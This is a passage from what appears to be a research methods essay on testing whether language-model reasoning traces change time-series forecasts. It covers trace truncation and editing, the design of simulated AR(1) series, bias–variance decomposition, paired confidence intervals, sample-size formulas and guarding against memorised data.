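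The test shows that the observation affected the forecast, but it can't show that the trace did. The new value could change the trace and the forecast separately, and the two would still move together. Random variation can also look like an effect, so each version needs many runs. Changing one value also alters the rest of the problem slightly. With 40 values, the average falls by 0.5, so a model that estimates the average from the data should move its forecast by a little more than 4. A very unusual final value may even be a good reason to suspect that the process has changed.

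### Cutting the trace short

Researchers can see when a model settled on its forecast by stopping it at different points in its written reasoning and forcing an answer. If the answer stays at 110 until the model calculates the persistence, then drops to 102, the calculation probably corrected the forecast. If the answer rises from 106 to 116 after a passage about momentum, that suggests the reasoning strengthened the extrapolation. If it is 106 at every point, the written reasoning probably didn't change the forecast.

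Sarfati and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model an empty reasoning trace, so that it answered immediately. This answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 56% and 64% of two other sets. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it 4% of the time and became committed to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. These results support the view that reasoning mostly leaves an initial forecast unchanged. However, the questions were about news events, and the model often lacked the facts it needed, whereas a series of 40 numbers contains the information needed for a better forecast.

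An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no role. A model may check its first guess properly and find that it was right. It may also be able to reach the same forecast both immediately and by reasoning in writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a cut near the end can make a trace look useless even if an earlier passage determined the answer. Interrupting the model can also distort the result. A model that has to answer just after writing "sales rose by 6" may extrapolate more than it would have two sentences later.

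### Replacing the argument

Rewriting the reasoning is the most direct way to test whether it controls the forecast. A researcher could take the trace that predicts another rise, replace the argument with one for reversal, and let the model continue. If the forecast falls from 116 towards 102, the written argument can change the answer, but if it stays at 116, something other than the argument is keeping it there.

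*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a similar test, which inserts errors into the reasoning and examines what the model writes next. According to the paper, this tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what follows, whereas cutting the reasoning short tests whether the model needs it. In earlier experiments described in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models often reached the correct answer even when their reasoning was cut short or contained inserted errors.

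How much a reasoning trace affects the answer probably depends on the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports research in which traces affected answers more when a problem needed more computation and when developers had trained the model to reason. The answers of larger models without that training tended not to depend on their traces. A trace may therefore affect the answer more when a reasoning model estimates persistence from 40 values than when a chat model picks "up", "level" or "down".

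A changed forecast shows that the model will follow an argument placed in its trace, but not that its original argument caused the original forecast. The model may treat the new text as an instruction, or it may copy the figure 102 if the text includes it. An argument for reversal without any numbers avoids the copying. An equally long passage that argues for neither direction shows how much the forecast moves just because someone has edited the trace.

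An unchanged forecast can also wrongly suggest that the trace has no effect. After the edit, the model may write that the inserted argument doesn't fit the data and return to its original reasoning. These new sentences are part of the trace, and they then control the forecast. Researchers can detect this by reading what the model writes after the edit, or prevent it by forcing an answer immediately after the inserted argument.

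## How to test a given model

To separate the four views, a researcher needs a model whose reasoning can be turned on and off, and time series for which the best forecast is known. Gao and colleagues had such series but did not compare reasoning on and off. Saxena and colleagues made that comparison, but in a market, where the best forecast depended on the other participants. An open-weight model such as Qwen3-32B, tested on simulated series, would meet both requirements.

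### Series that no fixed rule can pass

The researcher simulates AR(1) series at several levels of persistence, shows the model 40 values of each as text, and asks for the next value. The levels should include a negative one and a random walk. The table shows why, for series with an average of 100 and a latest value of 110. (A random walk has no long-run average, so in that row 100 is the average of the values shown.)

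| True persistence ρ | Best forecast | Always predict the average | Always perceive 0.6 | Always repeat the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 94 | 100 | 106 | 110 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 106 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 102 | 100 | 106 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 100 | 106 | 110 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 106 | 110 |

Testing only at low persistence, where overreaction tends to be strongest, can make a model that ignores the latest value look almost rational. A model that always predicts the average is exactly right at ρ = 0 and only two points off at ρ = 0.2, but it is ten points off on the random walk.

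The negative level tests for a different shortcut, which is moving every forecast part of the way back towards the average. When ρ is −0.6, the best forecast is on the other side of the average from the latest value, so a model using this shortcut never reaches it. Bini et al. and Gao et al. used levels from 0 to 1, so their tests could not detect the shortcut.

Every series should end about ten points from its average, half above and half below. The model's general tendency to give high numbers then cancels out, and no single series dominates the result. The researcher can simulate more series than necessary and keep the ones that meet this condition. This selection doesn't bias the test because the next shock doesn't depend on anything that came before.

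Some of the test series should have no real pattern. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used simulated samples in which one of eight candidate variables predicted returns, and others in which none did. Thirty of the samples without a true predictor included a highly persistent variable that could easily seem to predict returns by chance. Similarly, a forecasting test can include purely random series that happen to end with several rises in a row, which a model could mistake for a trend.

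The researcher should also run an ordinary regression on the same 40 values. The best forecast in the table assumes the forecaster knows ρ and the average, but the model has to estimate both. If the model comes as close to the best forecast as the regression does, its remaining error is probably due to limited data rather than a habit.

### Conditions to compare

All the conditions use the same weights, the same series and the same description of the task.

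| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Reasoning off, number only | The immediate forecast, which is the baseline |
| Reasoning off, short written argument before the number | Whether a few sentences of explanation change the forecast |
| Reasoning on, low effort | Whether a reasoning trace changes it |
| Reasoning on, high effort | Whether more reasoning changes it further |
| Reasoning off, specific warning about extrapolation | Whether naming the error is enough |
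| Code tool | Whether exact calculation removes the error |

The baseline has to be a bare number, without the short justification that Saxena and colleagues always asked for.

The warning should be tested on series with high persistence as well as low. Gao and colleagues warned Qwen3-32B not to neglect "longer-term patterns, base rates, or the possibility of reversion". This is good advice when ρ is 0.2 but misleading for a random walk, so a model that always follows it will improve on some series and get worse on others.

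With the code tool, the model can run the regression itself, and the researcher should check whether it did. If the tool corrects the forecasts but written reasoning doesn't, the model can probably choose the right calculation but can't carry it out reliably in text. If the model still extends the trend with the tool, the problem is its choice of method.

Effort settings don't reliably control how much a model writes, so the researcher should log how many tokens each call actually produces. The researcher should also count failed answers in each condition, because if a condition loses mainly its longest traces or its strangest answers, its remaining forecasts are no longer comparable with the others. Kraishan had to reserve extra tokens for the answer because long reasoning could otherwise cut it off. One model without reasoning also gave a raw quantity instead of an option number in 7.2%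 of its responses.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove random variation, because this can also change the average answer. For example, a model that answers 102 in 40% of runs and 110 in the other 60% averages 106.8, but at zero temperature it might answer 110 every time. Gao and colleagues, who used zero temperature, note that the answers can still change with the number of prompts the hardware processes together.

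### Fresh prompts and continuing conversations

A model that can see its own earlier forecasts may stick to them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports experiments in which a model received advice about a question it had already answered. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 33.2% of the time when it could not. It was more likely to change a visible answer if the answer was wrong, so it was not simply copying.

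Bini and colleagues kept earlier rounds in the prompt, and Saxena and colleagues showed each model its last two forecasts. Both designs copy the human experiments, in which people remember what they predicted, but they mix the influence of recent values with that of the model's own earlier forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts 106, the next value is 101, and the model then forecasts 103. With a mean of 100 and ρ at 0.2, the best forecast is 100.2. The latest value of 101 can't explain why the model's forecast is too high, but the model may be staying close to its earlier forecast of 106.

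The researcher should therefore run the test both in a continuing conversation and with fresh prompts. In the fresh version, each forecast gets a new prompt that contains only the series so far. If reasoning improves the fresh forecasts but not those in the continuing conversation, the model can correct an initial guess but tends to stick to a forecast it has already given.

### Bias and scatter

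Reasoning can improve a model's average forecast and still leave its individual forecasts almost as far off as before. If a model answers the same question many times, its error relative to the best forecast has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the best forecast, and variance is the square of the standard deviation of the answers. The numbers below are invented for the series with ρ = 0.2, where the best forecast is 102.

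| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 106 | 104.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Bias | 4 | 2.5 |
| Bias² | 16 | 6.25 |
| Variance | 1 | 9 |
| Mean squared error | 17 | 15.25 |

Reasoning cuts the bias by more than a third, but it also makes the answers vary more, so the mean squared error falls by only a tenth. Reasoning would therefore look very helpful in a study that reported only average forecasts, and barely helpful in one that reported only the total error.

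How much this matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks once gains little from reasoning here. Averaging ten answers divides the variance by ten but doesn't change the bias, so the error becomes 16.1 without reasoning and 7.15 with it. Markets also average forecasts, so disagreement partly cancels out in the price while any shared bias remains. Saxena and colleagues split the participants' squared errors into a shared part and a part due to disagreement. In markets with six different models, the shared part was 41%.

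The comparison should use the best forecast, not the value that came next. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 10, scoring against actual values adds 100 to both squared errors. They rise from 17 and 15.25 to 117 and 115.25, which makes the difference much harder to detect.

It is an open question whether reasoning increases scatter in forecasts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of error that comes from variance in models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and Qwen3, on tasks that included science questions and programming. The share was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer. When answers to the same question were split by length, the share was also higher in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate. But raising the reasoning budget slightly reduced the share in most models. As with bias, a trace that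 happens to run long is different from one that the researcher made longer. A higher share also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. In the invented example, the share rises from 6% to 59% while the total error falls.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to most questions. With fewer answers, chance makes the bias look larger than it is. For example, if ten answers have a standard deviation of 3, their average has a variance of 0.9, which inflates the estimate of bias² by 0.9 on average. The researcher can subtract this amount from the estimate.

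### When a lower forecast is worse

Now suppose the model gives the same answers for a series with ρ = 0.9, where the best forecast is 109. Without reasoning, the average of 106 is 3 points too low. With reasoning, the average of 104.5 is 4.5 points too low, and the mean squared error rises from 10 to 29.25. Reasoning lowers the average forecast by 1.5 points, as before, but here it makes the forecasts worse.

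In both series, the model's perceived persistence falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Reasoning has made it more cautious without helping it tell the two series apart. To detect this, the researcher can plot perceived persistence against true persistence and fit a line:

r = a + s·ρ

An accurate forecaster has an s of 1 and an a of 0. A model that treats every series alike has an s of 0, as this model does with and without reasoning. The people Afrouzi and colleagues tested had an s of about 0.5. Correction should move s towards 1, whereas general caution lowers a and leaves s unchanged.

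### Why the number of series matters most

The unit of analysis is the series, because repeated calls only measure the model's forecasts for each series more precisely. A researcher could ask a model about one series 1,000 times and learn its average forecast almost exactly, but still learn little about how it forecasts other series. If the last few values in that series happen to rise smoothly, all 1,000 answers may follow the trend for that reason. In a continuing conversation, the whole conversation counts as one unit.

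Kraishan followed this rule by treating 12,350 calls as evidence about 30 scenarios. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* counts its 350 simulated samples separately from its 430 runs, because each agent worked on 40 of the samples three times. Ignoring this grouping can make a result look far more certain than it is. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

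The comparison between conditions should be paired. For each series, the researcher averages the answers in each condition and subtracts one average from the other. For series that end below their average, the sign is reversed, so that a negative difference always means less extrapolation. The 95% interval for the mean difference is

mean difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences / √number of series)

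Suppose 100 series with ten answers per condition give a mean difference of −1.5 points and a standard deviation of 3.16. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.12 to −0.88. If the researcher wrongly treated the ten pairs of answers for each series as independent, the interval would be less than half as wide.

Pairing helps because a series that is difficult in one condition is usually difficult in the other, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from a test of 164 programming problems. Two models had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant with unpaired single answers, but only by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

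Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a paired test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, it is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here ω is how much the true effect varies from series to series, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of repeated answers in the two conditions, and K is the number of answers per series in each condition. The next table uses the standard deviations of 1 and 3 from the invented example and assumes ω is 3. The effect is half a point, which changes perceived persistence by 0.05.

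| Answers per series in each condition | Series needed | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 597 | 1,194 |
| 2 | 440 | 1,760 |
| 10 | 314 | 6,280 |

Asking once about many series takes far fewer queries than asking ten times about fewer series. Averaging repeated answers is more useful on a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, whereas new simulated series are easy to generate. Two answers per series are a good compromise because they also show how much the model's answers vary on the same series. These numbers apply to each level of persistence separately, since reasoning may help at some levels and hurt at others. Large effects require far fewer series. With one answer per condition, 67 series would be enough to detect the 1.5-point change in the example.

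A non-significant result alone does not show that reasoning has no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which the researcher sets in advance to define the range of differences too small to matter. If the bounds are half a point either way, an interval from −0.3 to 0.4 supports the conclusion that reasoning has no important effect, while an interval from −1.8 to 0.6 leaves the question open. With ten answers per series, the researcher would need about 420 series, not 314, for an 80% chance of getting an interval within the bounds when the true effect is zero.

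The same paper includes a null test, which compares two batches of answers from the same model under the same conditions. A clear difference between two batches of forecasts made without step-by-step reasoning would point to a fault in the procedure.

Comparing five conditions with the baseline at five levels of persistence gives 25 comparisons, about one of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The researcher should name the main comparison beforehand and correct the others for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies this correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might want to omit.

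### Preventing recall

A model can often recall what happened next in real data, but not in a simulated series. If it recalls a market crash, it may predict a fall after a run of gains and so appear not to extrapolate. Reasoning could give it more chances to recognise the period, and its forecasts would then improve even if its tendency to extrapolate hadn't changed.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether American economic growth in a given quarter would be above or below its long-run average, and told it to use nothing from after 2010. It was right for 98.0% of the post-2010 quarters within its training data, almost the same as for earlier quarters. It was right for only 40% of the quarters after its training data ended, though there were just five.

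Removing names and dates does not reliably stop a model from recognising its test data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' earnings calls without names, places, numbers or dates, and it still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Anonymising should work better on a list of twelve returns, which contains fewer clues than a transcript, but a distinctive crash could still reveal the period. *MemTrial* (2026) tested models on choosing investments. Even with dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month in the period before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points a month afterwards. Different market conditions in the two periods might explain part of that gap.

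Researchers can also measure recall directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, with a third option for not knowing. The model gave "up" and "down" a combined average probability of 0.88 for dates in 2020, 0.016 for 2023 and zero for 2024, which was after its training data ended. Its forecasts from news headlines also predicted returns better where this probability was higher, which suggests that remembered outcomes influenced the forecasts. A low score is evidence against recall but doesn't rule it out, because a different prompt might still elicit the remembered outcome.

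The safest real data are outcomes that occurred after the developer released the model. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) recommends using the release date because stated training cutoffs are vague and often wrong. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further by collecting forecasts of economic figures before the figures are published. The code tool must not have internet access in such a test, or the model could look up the outcome.

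Recall can also distort tests on simulated data, because the model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Afrouzi and colleagues used a long-run average of zero and shocks with a standard deviation of 20, and both Bini and colleagues and Gao and colleagues kept those values. A model trained on those descriptions could move its forecasts towards zero. That would not work with an average of 137, shocks with a standard deviation of 12 and a persistence of 0.35. In the market experiment, an average dividend of 4.2 and an interest rate of 6% would raise the fundamental value from 60 to 70, so a forecast that stayed at 60 would indicate recall.

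### Reading the results

The researcher can test whether the effect depends on ability by repeating the procedure with a weaker and a stronger model from the same family, and whether it depends on environment by describing the same numbers once as a company's sales and once as the output of a random device. The researcher should record their predictions before running these tests.

These comparisons show how switching reasoning on affected the forecasts, but not whether the written argument caused the change. Testing that requires editing or cutting the trace.

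| Average forecasts with reasoning on | Scatter | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the best forecast at low, high and negative persistence, with s nearer to 1 | Any change, reported separately | Reasoning corrects the habit |
| Unchanged, with the whole interval inside the bounds and traces of substantial length | Unchanged | Reasoning does nothing |
| Further from the best forecast in the direction of the latest value or trend | Any change, reported separately | Reasoning strengthens the habit |
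| Unchanged, with the whole interval inside the bounds | Clearly larger or smaller | Reasoning only changes the scatter |
| Closer to the average everywhere, even where they were already too close | Any change, reported separately | Reasoning makes the model more cautious, not more accurate |
| Better in some models or settings and worse in others, as predicted in advance | Any change, reported separately | The effect depends on ability or environment |
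| Interval too wide to exclude either no effect or an important one | Any change, reported separately | The test needs more series |
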